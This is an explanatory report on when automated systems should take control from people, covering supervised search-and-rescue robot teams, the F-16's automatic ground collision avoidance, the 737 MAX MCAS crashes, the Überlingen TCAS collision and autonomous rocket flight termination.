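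Each robot kept exploring and building its own map when it was out of contact. When two robots came within range, they exchanged data, so either could later explore a side passage that the other had left unexplored. A robot with unsent data could drive back towards the base until it had uploaded everything and collected the other robots' data. It could also deliver another robot's data, which spared that robot the trip. Robots also returned to the base when their batteries were low. They could drop small radio relays to extend the network, but only when the supervisor ordered it.

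A returning robot delivered its map and a list of possible finds, each with a picture and a position. The detection software had to be very sensitive to work in unfamiliar places, so it produced many false alarms. Sending them all would have overwhelmed the supervisor. In the final, the robots therefore tracked objects over time and sent far fewer possible finds.

The robots had wide freedom to move, but the supervisor had to approve or reject each claimed find. In the final, a team could submit only 45 reports for 40 hidden objects, so more than five wrong reports would leave it unable to report them all. A similar division of work makes sense in a disaster, where a false report can needlessly send a crew into a dangerous building. The crew chief, however, may prefer an uncertain report now to a confirmed one in five minutes.

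### What the supervisor added and lost

After Covid-19 forced DARPA to cancel its cave round, the CSIRO team staged four one-hour runs of its own in caves in Queensland. The team scored 16 of 44 possible points. The robots detected 14 of the objects that scored, and the operator spotted the other two by studying the map. The operator drove a robot by hand for less than nine minutes of the four hours.

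The team then ran a direct comparison outdoors, with two expert operators, three courses and 12 runs of 30 minutes each. The operator could intervene freely in half the runs and could only confirm or reject the robots' finds in the rest. Most runs used three robots, and each course held 16 objects.

| | Operator could intervene | Robots explored alone |
|---|---|---|
| Objects scored, out of 96 | 90 | 81 |
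| Ground covered | 17,714 m² | 15,937 m² |
| Average time to the first detection | 2 min 24 s | 3 min 2 s |
| Average wait before the operator looked at a find | 1 min 43 s | 1 min 8 s |
| Average time from looking to submitting | 1 min 41 s | 31 s |
| Falls and safety stops | 2 | 3 |

The operators added about one object in ten, mostly with light guidance. On average they drove a robot by hand for about two minutes per run. They sent robots into areas that looked promising on the map and pushed them through narrow gaps. On one course, the unassisted robots failed to get past a narrow passage that an operator had helped them through.

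Part of the gap has other causes. Operators could correct the position of a find in the runs where they could intervene, but not in the autonomous runs. In one autonomous run, the operator classified two objects only after time had run out. Luck also matters with only six runs on each side. The assisted team reached 15 objects 11.5 minutes sooner in one pair of runs, but the unassisted team reached all 16 about 4 minutes sooner in another. The difference between two safety events and three is too small to show that either approach was safer.

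Operators processed the robots' reports more slowly when they could also direct the robots. A find then waited about 3.5 minutes from detection to submission, compared with under 2 minutes when they could not. Some of that difference may be due to practice, because each operator directed the robots in the first run and saw the same objects again in the second. No one had told the operators to hurry, either. But the delay fits the waiting time in the fan-out formula. When robots are searching for survivors, a rescue service should have a second person read the reports.

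Operators can also do damage. One recalled an earlier cave run in which they took over from robots they didn't trust, rolled the robots over and broke equipment. Another admitted to intervening more often one day partly because he was in a bad mood. After watching the autonomous runs, both said they trusted the robots more and would leave them alone more often.

Both men had led or assisted in about 100 runs, and few fire services will have anyone with that much experience. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) tested 27 people in a simulator from the same CSIRO programme: 11 novices, 11 with some knowledge of robotics, and five with substantial experience. Each watched a robot explore four tunnels and could intervene once per tunnel by setting a point for it to drive to. The designers had included a place where the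 robot would go wrong.

Novices stepped in earliest, often as soon as the robot stopped or came close to a wall. Experienced operators gave it time to free itself, then placed the point to lead it away from the trouble. In a simulation of what happened next, the robot covered more ground after help from the two more knowledgeable groups than it did alone. Help from novices made no significant difference, although they were as confident in their decisions as the experts were. In the third tunnel, the robot did better alone than with human help.

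The design was hard on novices because those who intervened too early had used up their only chance, whereas a real supervisor could try again. The expert group was tiny, and the statistical analysis appears to treat each person's four attempts as if they came from four people, which makes the differences look more certain than they are. It is still plausible that an untrained supervisor should wait a little longer than feels natural. Most participants, especially novices, wanted the robot to ask for help, which would solve the timing problem if the robot can detect that it is stuck and can still communicate.

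### When the link fails

A link too weak for live video can still be enough to operate a robot. In an INL experiment with 64 people, half saw live video and half saw a simple 3D map that the robot drew as it went. Both groups explored about equally well, and the map group steered into obstacles less often. The video needed 3 million bits per second, while the entire map display needed 64,000. A casualty may be hard to recognise on such a map, but the robot can send still pictures when it finds something.

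If contact does fail, the robot has four basic options:

| Option | When it is right | When it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | The dropout is likely to be short, or the next step could injure someone | The robot is in fire, rising water or strong radiation, or is a drone low on battery |
| Retrace the path until contact returns | The robot is in rubble or a tunnel and knows the way back is passable | The passage has collapsed, or the robot slid down a slope that it cannot climb |
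| Return to the start | The battery is low, or the mission is over | Radio contact would resume much nearer |
| Continue the search | Time is short, the robot has nothing urgent to report and can still get back | Rescue helicopters share the airspace, or loose rubble lies above people |

A tracked robot can usually stand still for a long time at little cost. A drone uses almost as much energy to hover as to fly. If it has 20 minutes of flight and took 8 minutes to get where it is, it needs 8 to get back and has only 4 for everything else. The best way home also depends on where it is. In the open, climbing to a safe height and flying straight back avoids most obstacles. Inside a building, the same manoeuvre would drive it into the ceiling, so it should retrace its path. (An armed drone that loses its link poses a different problem, since carrying on may kill someone.)

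The right choice also depends on what the robot has found. Suppose a robot that moves at 0.5 metres per second detects a probable survivor 300 metres beyond radio range. If it turns back at once, it can report the find in 10 minutes. If it first searches the same area for another 20 minutes, the report takes half an hour. A robot that has found nothing should normally keep searching until it reaches its time or battery limit. After a probable find, it should head for the nearest point with a signal, or pass the news to another robot, and then resume the search.

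KHG tries to avoid the choice by keeping its robots connected to their operators. It can run a cable to some machines, raise a 34-metre radio mast outside a building, and send a relay station inside on a heavy tracked robot. These methods are slow to set up and a cable can snag, but they suit responders who want a person in control throughout. They would be less useful in several kilometres of unknown tunnel.

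### From competitions to disasters

The competition results are good evidence that a few robots can search an unfamiliar place with very little steering. They are much weaker evidence about rescue as a whole, because the robots looked for objects and did not have to clear debris or treat anyone. Teams also had little reason to rush news of a survivor to the surface, since a mannequin earned the same point whether it was found in the first minute or the last, and time counted only as a tie-break. Communication was even easier in the outdoor comparison, because the team had placed the radio relays beforehand. People also followed the robots and could stop them before they did any damage.

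Responders have been slower to hand over control to robots than the competitions might suggest. After the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, plant workers in protective suits drove robots for hours, with brief training, while their radiation alarms sounded. Some of the robots had autonomous functions, but Chiou and colleagues write that the responders did not trust these functions and relied on direct teleoperation.

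Practice seems to be changing where responders have worked with researchers beforehand. Chiou and colleagues cite crews that used functions such as 3D mapping or semi-autonomous control after the Italian earthquakes at Mirandola in 2012 and Amatrice in 2016, and after a fire in an industrial hall reported in 2021. These uses are more modest than a team of robots searching alone for an hour.

The return trip may be the easiest task to hand over to the robot next. The robot has already travelled the route, the risk to others is low, and the function is useful whenever the link fails. Getting the robot out was also the part that the tired trainees in Karlsruhe needed help with.

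## Aircraft that take control from the pilot

An aircraft in a dive cannot stop and wait, as a rescue robot that loses contact usually can, and its pilot may be unconscious, disoriented or looking at something else. Some aircraft therefore carry systems that move the controls without the pilot's permission. One of these systems has saved a dozen fighter jets, while another played a central part in two airliner crashes that killed 346 people.

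### How an F-16 avoids the ground

Pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground, an accident known as controlled flight into terrain. A hard turn in a fighter can drain blood from the pilot's brain and cause a blackout. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012) report in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* that controlled flight into terrain caused a quarter of the US Air Force's fighter losses over forty years.

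The Air Force tried warnings first. The warnings had to come early enough for the pilot to react and manoeuvre, so they often sounded when nothing was wrong, and pilots learned to ignore them. Other pilots missed them because they were overloaded, disoriented or unconscious. More training did not prevent the accidents, and experienced pilots had them as often as others.

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) flies the recovery itself. Lockheed Martin, the Air Force Research Laboratory and NASA developed it over about 25 years, and it entered service on the F-16 in 2014. An early version used a radar altimeter, which measures only the height above the ground directly below and cannot detect a mountain ahead. The current version finds the aircraft's position on a digital terrain map and scans the area ahead of the aircraft. The scanned area is a fan in straight flight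 and a lopsided fan in a turn. In a steep dive it is an octagon, because the aircraft could leave the dive in any direction. The software divides this area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each, which gives a side view of the terrain ahead.

It then calculates the path the aircraft would follow if it immediately rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5 g, or five times normal weight. As soon as any part of that path touches the terrain profile, the system begins this recovery automatically. A jet can point straight at a mountain for some time without triggering the system, as long as a pull-up would still clear the ridge. The pilot gets control back once the aircraft is clear of the terrain.

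The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16’s Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes a cockpit video of an automatic recovery. A student pilot blacked out in a turn of up to 8.4 g, and the jet fell from 17,000 feet with its afterburner on. The instructor radioed "Two, recover!" three times. Auto GCAS took over at about 8,700 feet (2,650 metres) and 650 knots (1,200 km/h).

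If the jet was still pointing 55 degrees below the horizon, it was losing about 270 metres of altitude per second. A 5 g pull-up from that dive takes roughly another 1,150 metres. If the recovery had started four seconds later, the jet would have levelled out about 400 metres above sea level. Much of Arizona, where the student's squadron is based, is higher than that.

### Why the system waits so long

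Griffin and colleagues list three requirements in order of precedence:

1. Do no harm: the system must not cause an accident.
2. Do not interfere: it must not prevent the pilot from carrying out the mission.
3. Prevent collisions with the ground.

Preventing a ground collision is the system's lowest priority. If a recovery might harm the aircraft or interfere with the mission, the system stays inactive. For example, it switches itself off if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, according to the FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which explains the design for civil aircraft. A pull-up in an inverted aircraft would fly it into the ground. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (2025) divides the "do no harm" requirement into more specific ones: the recovery must not injure the pilot, overstress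 the airframe or make the aircraft uncontrollable, and the pilot must be able to intervene.

This order makes sense because pilots turn off a system that keeps interrupting them. The earlier threshold formula favours acting even on weak evidence when a missed action kills and a needless one does not, but an unwanted pull-up does more harm than spoiling a manoeuvre if it leads pilots to switch the system off. Suppose a version that acts early would prevent 99% of collisions, but one pilot in five switches it off. It then prevents only 79%. A version that acts later and prevents 95% does better if everyone leaves it on.

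Waiting also makes it clearer whether the pilot needs help. A pilot on a bombing run may dive at the ground on purpose, but an alert one will pull up before the last moment. Billie Flynn, a Lockheed test pilot, told Aviation Today (2018) that 1.5 seconds was the last point at which an alert pilot could prevent a crash. A pilot who has done nothing by then almost certainly needs help.

Skoog's NASA briefing on the flight tests, *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology / Fighter Risk Reduction Project*, expresses the margin as "available reaction time", the number of seconds the recovery could be delayed and still succeed. Time is a better measure than height because 100 metres is ample in a shallow descent but useless in a steep dive. On the most dangerous runs, crews were to start with a margin of at least 4 seconds and reduce it to 3, 2 and finally 1.5. The programme also tested for unwanted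 activations. On the last flight, the jet flew low enough to kick up dust from the desert floor without triggering one, according to an engineer on the design team cited in Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes automatic ground collision avoidance flight testing*.

Because the aircraft waits so long before taking control, nobody can check its decision first. Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* notes that by the trigger point, it is much too late for a person to understand the danger and fly the recovery.

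### What the pilot can still do

The pilot can cancel a recovery that has begun. On an earlier test version, the pilot did this by pressing a paddle switch at the base of the control stick or by pushing the stick forward with 19 pounds of force (about 85 newtons). Neither action requires the pilot to work out what has gone wrong. According to Fabara's Air Force article *Keeping the warfighter safe*, the pilot can also end the later version's recovery at any time.

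NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Skoog on tests in which pilots could make small corrections against the automatic recovery. Overriding it for 0.3 seconds lost hundreds of feet of height. The engineers therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw during the recovery, but let the pilot pull up harder. A disoriented pilot who only partly trusts the system may steer the wrong way, so it is safer for the pilot to either let the recovery finish or switch it off than to share the controls.

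A second function, the Pilot Activated Recovery System, lets a pilot who is disoriented but conscious start an automatic recovery manually.

Fighter pilots resisted Auto GCAS at first. Their opinion reversed completely within weeks of its introduction, Skoog said in an interview quoted in AOPA's *Automation saves another pilot*. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves since late 2014, involving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The head of the company's Israeli division gave the same totals in December 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The government's figure, on the Air Force Research Laboratory's undated page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, is 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Both organisations helped to build the system, and a count of saves doesn't show how often it pulled up needlessly.

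### One sensor on the 737 MAX

In September 2018, Aviation Today asked Boeing whether airliners might get a similar system. Boeing said it saw no economic or safety benefit and that its philosophy was for pilots "to remain in full control" when pulling up from terrain or avoiding other aircraft. Five weeks later, Lion Air Flight 610, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed into the Java Sea after its software repeatedly pushed the nose down against the pilots' efforts. All 189 people on board died. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in a similar way, killing 157 people.

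The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight control software on the 737 MAX. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how the plane handled at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. MCAS compensated by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose. It was active only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up.

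The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. When that sensor showed too high an angle, MCAS could turn the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees in just over nine seconds. Pilots could stop MCAS and turn the stabiliser themselves with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. But if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds after they released the switches, MCAS started again. Boeing had limited the size of each movement but not the number, so a faulty sensor could cause MCAS to move the stabiliser repeatedly.

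Indonesia's accident report found that the sensor on the Lion Air jet, a replacement fitted the day before, read 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times, then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too short to counteract the system.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

In its safety assessment, Boeing treated an unwanted MCAS activation as a fault that pilots could handle. Carmakers count on drivers in a similar way under ISO 26262. In September 2019 the NTSB, which took part in both foreign investigations, compared the assumptions with what the crews had faced:

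| What Boeing assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement | A false stall warning shook the control column on both flights; the Lion Air crew also had alerts about disagreeing airspeeds and altitudes |
| They would immediately trim the aircraft back | The Lion Air captain did so, but MCAS kept restarting |
| They would use a memorised procedure to cut off the electric trim if necessary | The Lion Air crew never did; the Ethiopian crew did, but with the aircraft still badly out of trim |

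Boeing had tested the fault in a simulator by making the stabiliser move, but had not simulated the sensor failure that would cause the movement in flight. The test pilots therefore had one clear symptom, while the airline crews had several at once, most of which suggested other problems. Pilots respond to a stall warning by lowering the nose, and conflicting airspeeds have their own checklist. The Lion Air first officer was looking for that checklist while the captain struggled to counter the trim.

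The assumed response time also left little margin for a slow reaction. In 2020, a congressional investigation published a Boeing document that gave a typical reaction time of about 4 seconds and recorded that a reaction slower than 10 seconds had proved catastrophic in a simulator. The drivers' takeover times described earlier varied by much more than the 6 seconds between these figures, even though the drivers did not have to cope with a shaking control column.

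The NTSB asked the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, to make Boeing reassess the MAX, taking into account all the alerts a single fault could set off, and then to require the same for other airliners. It also called for better methods, developed with human-factors specialists, of testing assumptions about pilots, and for displays that help crews find the most important failure among many. These recommendations apply beyond MCAS, because a safety assessment that examines one fault and one symptom at a time will overestimate how well a crew can respond whenever one fault has many symptoms.

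### Why the cut-out did not save them

The 737 MAX had two switches between the pilots' seats that could stop MCAS by cutting power to the electric trim. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew used them on the same aircraft and landed safely, with a third pilot in the cockpit. Defenders of the design could cite that flight as proof that the fault was survivable.

A crew could survive an MCAS malfunction if they diagnosed it correctly. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The procedure for a runaway stabiliser described continuous movement, whereas MCAS moved the stabiliser, paused and moved it again. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the control column also stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down. MCAS bypassed that safeguard because it was designed to act while a pilot was pulling back.

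The Ethiopian crew called for the cut-out about 35 seconds after MCAS first moved the stabiliser. By then MCAS had acted twice, and the pilots had reversed only part of the movement. The cut-out stops the electric motor but leaves the stabiliser where the motor put it. To raise the nose, the pilots had to move the stabiliser with a hand wheel, and the first officer reported that this was not working. The engines were still at take-off thrust, the aircraft was flying faster than its permitted maximum, and the force of the air on the tail made the wheel very hard to turn.

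More than two minutes later, the flight recorder registered two brief electric commands to raise the nose, so the crew had probably switched the power back on. MCAS then pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft hit the ground within half a minute.

The NTSB and the French investigators objected that Ethiopia's final report included too little about the crew, particularly the thrust setting. They have a point, since a slower aircraft would have been easier to trim by hand. But Boeing had assumed in its assessment that the fault would not demand exceptional skill or strength. A realistic estimate of the time pilots needed to use this cut-out would have to include recognising the fault among several alerts and turning the stabiliser back by hand before the speed made that impossible.

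### Two instructions over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a person overruled correct advice from an automated system, unlike in the MAX crashes, where the pilots fought a system that was wrong. A Bashkirian Airlines Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both carried the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which exchanges data between aircraft and issues instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. TCAS doesn't move the controls, so its effectiveness depends on the pilots following its instructions.

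The German accident report of 2004 gives this sequence:

| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS alerts both crews to nearby traffic |
| 43 | The air traffic controller tells the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS tells the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 | TCAS tells the Tupolev to climb faster |

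The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board. One of the Tupolev's pilots had pointed out the TCAS instruction to climb, but another answered that the controller was guiding them down.

The controller did not know what instructions TCAS had given either crew. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested, and maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and degraded the system that should have warned him of the conflict. He noticed the danger late and told one crew to descend, which would have worked if TCAS had not already been directing the other aircraft to descend.

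The Tupolev's crew did not break a clear rule either. The investigators found that the international rules and the operators' procedures were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Tupolev's manual treated obedience to air traffic control as the main protection against a collision, and TCAS as an additional aid. Seventeen months earlier, two Japan Airlines jets carrying a total of 677 people had narrowly missed each other after the same kind of conflict between air traffic control and TCAS.

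In November 2003 the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets global aviation rules, ruled that pilots must follow a TCAS command even if it conflicts with a controller's instruction, unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. They must never manoeuvre in the opposite direction to the command. Once a pilot reports such a command, the controller must stop trying to change that aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

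The argument for obeying TCAS over a controller is based on coordination as much as speed. TCAS takes account of the instructions given to the other aircraft's crew, and updates its own about once a second. A controller's radar updates more slowly, and the controller cannot tell what TCAS has instructed. The rule still depends on both crews obeying TCAS, so a later version of the software can reverse its instructions if one aircraft keeps manoeuvring the wrong way. On many Airbus jets, the autopilot can now fly the manoeuvre itself.

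### What made the difference

| | Auto GCAS | MCAS in 2018 | TCAS at Überlingen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the trigger | High; monitors disable the system if its data look unreliable | Low; one sensor and no cross-check | High; the threat was real |
| Duration | Seconds, then control returns | About nine seconds at a time, without a limit on repeats | 36 seconds of advice |
| Ease of override | One switch or a push on the stick | Two switches after a diagnosis, then a heavy wheel | Very easy; pilots could ignore it |
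| Who has precedence | The pilot, who can always cancel | Nobody; pilot and software undid each other's inputs | Unclear |

A better trigger would have prevented both MAX crashes, and it need not require duplicating every component. Griffin and colleagues allow parts of Auto GCAS to run on equipment without a backup, provided that monitors in the flight control computer check it and can block a recovery. When its data are unreliable, Auto GCAS does nothing and leaves the pilot no worse off than before, whereas MCAS acted on bad data repeatedly.

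The trigger was reliable over Überlingen, but the crew could easily override it, and doing so did harm. A brief correction by the pilot during an Auto GCAS recovery can also be worse than none. An easy override therefore helps mainly when the machine is likely to be wrong, or when the person can tell that it is. The Tupolev's crew lacked a rule, learned in advance, for deciding which instruction to ignore, and nobody can work out such a rule in 36 seconds while two voices give opposite orders.

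Boeing redesigned MCAS, and the FAA approved the changes in November 2020. The software now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and shuts itself off if they disagree by too much. It acts only once each time the angle of attack rises too high, and pilots can always counter its movement of the stabiliser by pulling on the control column. Pilots now also train for an MCAS malfunction in a simulator.

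### Newer systems

Automatic recovery is spreading to more military aircraft. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) quotes the Navy's 2026 budget request as saying that the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) could have prevented "multiple fatal F/A-18 mishaps over the past two decades". Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the Navy will now begin installing it on Super Hornets and Growlers. Older Hornets have received a related system that takes over the controls when a crash could be imminent (Naval Aviation News, 2026). Israel is about to fit Auto GCAS to its F-16s.

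Taiwan has waited longer for Auto GCAS because its older F-16s have analogue flight controls, which need a special hybrid computer to run it. In December 2025 a Taiwanese pilot blacked out and fell from 20,000 to 6,000 feet before calls from a wingman woke him. On 6 January 2026 another F-16 disappeared off the east coast at night after its pilot reported a mission-computer fault that hid his flight path and altitude, according to FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears*. The air force asked the United States to speed up the installation.

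Auto GCAS might well have helped in December, but it is more doubtful that it would have helped in January. A former F-16 instructor told NOWnews in *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼* (2026) that the system depends on data from the mission computer and would not have worked if the computer had failed. A drawback of "do no harm" is that the fault that deprives the pilot of flight information may also switch off the protection. Taiwan's defence minister has promised to finish the installation by the end of 2027.

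Light aircraft are a harder case because they cannot climb as steeply as a fighter. Their version of the system has to choose between a straight climb and a climbing turn to either side. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Hook, Urban and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of a NASA design in more than 60,000 simulated situations, where it prevented 98.5% of the collisions. When run against records of more than 8,000 real flights, the design would have taken control unnecessarily on over 30% of them, especially near airports, where pilots approach the ground on purpose. These unnecessary takeovers fail the second requirement in the F-16's ranking, regardless of how many collisions the system prevents.

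*14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)* (LeClair, Stone and Winiecki, 2024) reports few unwanted activations of a related version in 53 test flights. Tuning may solve the problem, but 61 hours with a professional test team are much weaker evidence than thousands of ordinary flights.

Automatic emergency landing systems take control for much longer. Garmin's Autoland, which the FAA first approved in 2020, chooses an airport, flies there, announces the emergency by radio, lands and stops on the runway. A passenger can start it with a button, and it can start by itself if the pilot stops responding. A pilot can cancel it by disconnecting the autopilot. Taking control for many minutes is acceptable because there may be nobody on board able to fly the aircraft.

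On 20 December 2025, Garmin's Autoland system safely landed a Beechcraft King Air near Denver. Garmin called this the system's first use from start to finish in a real emergency. The aircraft had lost cabin pressure, and the system had engaged automatically. It broadcast a radio message that the pilot was incapacitated, but according to the operator, both pilots were conscious and wearing oxygen masks. They could have taken back control, but chose to let the system land because of the ice, cloud and mountains around them.

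## Rockets that destroy themselves without an order

An F-16's automatic recovery returns the aircraft to level flight, and the pilot can then take over. A rocket that has lost its steering cannot level out, hover or land, and its engines may be pushing hundreds of tonnes of fuel and oxidiser towards a town. Large rockets therefore carry a flight termination system, typically explosive charges that tear open the tanks. The system is meant to use up the propellant in the air and drop the wreckage into the sea or an area the operator has cleared.

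On 15 February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket veered off course immediately after lift-off and crashed near a village. The science journalist Jonathan O'Callaghan wrote in Aerospace America in 2023 that the Chinese government reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. The rocket had a termination system. Wayne Eleazer, a retired US Air Force officer, told O'Callaghan that China chose not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

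### The officer on the ground

Until 2017, a range safety officer on the ground at Cape Canaveral sent any destruct command by hand, according to DSIAC, a US military information centre. The officer's displays showed tracking data and the rocket's instantaneous impact point, the place where it would hit the ground if its thrust stopped then. Analysts drew limits on a map before the launch, and if the impact point crossed one, the officer sent a radio command that fired the rocket's destruct charges.

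In August 1998 an exposed wire shorted the guidance computer of a Titan IV about 40 seconds after lift-off from Cape Canaveral, and the rocket went out of control. The safety staff destroyed it at 45 seconds. That delay fits an estimate by Brian Hall of NASA, quoted by O'Callaghan, that a person typically needs three to five seconds to decide.

The analysts had to allow for those seconds when they drew the limits. The FAA's guidance document *Flight Abort Rule Development* (2021) counts the delay from the moment the rocket crosses a limit until the abort is complete, for example when the impact point stops moving. Tracking, data processing, displays, the radio link and the charges all add to it. The hardware usually takes less than a second, and the person is usually the slowest and least predictable part. Officers take longer if the rocket looked normal until it failed, so operators are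 expected to time them in simulated failures. Some officers learn to act before the rocket reaches the limit, which saves time but presumably raises the chance of destroying a rocket that would have stayed within it.

Suppose a failing rocket's impact point is moving towards a coast at 2 kilometres per second. If the officer needs 4 seconds and the equipment 1 second, the limit must lie at least 10 kilometres before the last safe point. An automatic system with a total delay of half a second needs only 1 kilometre. A healthy rocket may need the other 9 kilometres, so a slow safety system can rule out a route.

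### How the onboard system decides

An autonomous flight safety system moves the decision onto the rocket. Herman, in *Air Force Eastern Range innovates, expedites access to space*, describes the US Air Force's version as a self-contained unit, independent of the rest of the rocket. Combined with the FAA's guidance, the process is roughly this:

1. Before the launch, safety analysts simulate normal flights and failures, write the limits as rules that a computer can check, and load them into the unit.
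2. During the flight, satellite navigation and inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation, provide separate estimates of the rocket's position and speed.
3. Redundant processors calculate where the rocket is heading and compare the result with the rules. Some rules cover the rocket's condition, such as how fast it is rotating.
4. If the data conflict, the system follows a voting scheme. With three sources, for example, two that agree can outvote the third.
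5. If the rocket has broken a rule, the system fires the charges without a command from the ground.

Independent position data matter because a faulty guidance computer may send a rocket off course while calculating that it is on course. An older US rule, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2012), let operators use guidance data for a destruct decision only after an independent tracking source had validated them.

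Some rules are stricter than a boundary on a map and require a rocket to pass a check before it flies over a populated coast. Its thrust, tank pressure and course must be within expected ranges, and it must still be able to reach orbit. If the rocket fails, the system destroys it over the sea. In the FAA's example, a rocket launched from Virginia will cross part of South America. If debris would last fall short of land at 230 seconds after lift-off, and the system has a delay of 2 seconds, the check must come at 228 seconds.

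The system also needs a rule for missing data, which may mean a broken sensor on a healthy rocket or a rocket that is coming apart. When data stop arriving, it starts a countdown and destroys the rocket if they have not returned by the end. The FAA wants the countdown to be long enough to outlast ordinary dropouts but to end before the rocket could reach a limit. A rocket that had already strayed too far to complete any useful mission gets no countdown unless destroying it at once would endanger more people. Over a populated area, the system should wait until a rocket flying normally would have passed the area. This follows from a general US requirement that destroying a rocket not put the public at greater risk than letting it fly on.

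SpaceX had flown versions of the system on earlier rockets to refine it, according to Vandenberg Space Force Base's *30th safety personnel prove integral to automated system's integration*. On 19 February 2017, a Falcon 9 carrying cargo to the International Space Station was the first rocket to rely on the system at either of the Air Force's two main launch ranges. Wayne Monteith, the general who had approved its use, told O'Callaghan that the launch was "very tense".

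Howard Schindzielorz, the chief engineer of Monteith's unit, said that the new system "shifts the workload to the front-end of the launch process". People still decide how much danger justifies destroying a rocket, but they do so before the launch, without knowing what will go wrong. Users of some weapons also rely on limits set in advance. The analysts have time to simulate a rule and argue about it, while an officer with four seconds to act does not. US launch rules also require a team independent of the developers to test safety-critical software, and they forbid anyone from approving their own work on it.

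### How danger to the public sets the reliability

As with the performance levels for factory machinery, the required reliability depends on how much harm a failure could do. US launch rules measure this harm in conditional expected casualties, the average number of people who would be killed or seriously injured if a particular failure happened and nothing stopped the rocket. The figure excludes the chance of the failure because, according to an FAA presentation, estimates of how often a rocket will fail are very uncertain.

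The thresholds below come from eCFR's *Safety criteria*, the government's online edition of the rules, and were in force in August 2026:

| Conditional expected casualties | Section that applies | Required reliability at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| More than 0.01 | 450.145 | 0.999, separately for the parts on the rocket and on the ground |
| 0.001 to 0.01 | 450.143 | No figure in the rules; 0.9 in draft guidance |
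| 0.001 or less | None | No termination system required |

The operator must use the worst reasonably foreseeable failure in any significant period of the flight. The figures cover only "uncontrolled areas", which the FAA's *High Consequence Event Protection* (2024) describes as typically everything outside the launch company's and site operator's property. A rocket with a sufficiently proven record can qualify without a termination system if the FAA agrees.

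The figure of 0.9 comes from the FAA's *Agency Advisory Circular*, published for comment in May 2025. The circular counts it as a failure if the system doesn't destroy a rocket when it should, or if it destroys a healthy one.

Suppose a rocket's steering fails as it passes a coastal town. If nothing stops the rocket, it has a 5% chance of hitting the town, and a hit would kill or seriously injure two people on average. The conditional expected casualties are 0.05 × 2 = 0.1, ten times the upper threshold, so the system needs a reliability of 0.999.

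The rules separately limit the total expected casualties among the general public to 0.0001 per launch, or one in 10,000 launches. If the steering fails on one launch in 100, the results for this failure alone are:

| Termination system | Expected casualties per launch |
|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 |
| Reliability 0.9 | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 |
| Reliability 0.999 | 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 0.000001 |

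Without a termination system, the launch would exceed the limit tenfold. With a system that has a reliability of 0.9, this one type of failure would still take up the whole limit, before counting any harm from debris after a successful destruction. The same system would be adequate on an emptier coast, where the same failure would cause 0.005 expected casualties.

The confidence requirement is hard to meet by testing alone. To show with 95% confidence that a system works at least 999 times in 1,000, an operator would need 2,995 tests without a failure. Showing that it works at least 9 times in 10 would take only 29. Operators can't destroy thousands of rockets in tests, so they have to combine tests of components with analysis of the design. The result is only as accurate as the analysts' assumptions about how the charges will affect a real rocket.

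### The Starship that did not break up

On 20 April 2023 SpaceX launched Starship from Texas on its first full test flight. *Starship after the dust settles* (Foust) reports that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, later said the rocket lost its steering 85 seconds into the flight. It began to tumble, and the onboard safety system issued a destruct command. A letter from the FAA (2023) to SpaceX records an "unexpected delay" between the command and the rocket's breakup.

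Musk put the delay at about 40 seconds. The rocket broke up 237 seconds after engine ignition, according to Spaceflight Now's *FAA concludes Starship mishap investigation, 63 corrective actions needed before second flight*. The command therefore probably came a little under 200 seconds after ignition. SpaceX did not answer when the outlet asked for the exact time.

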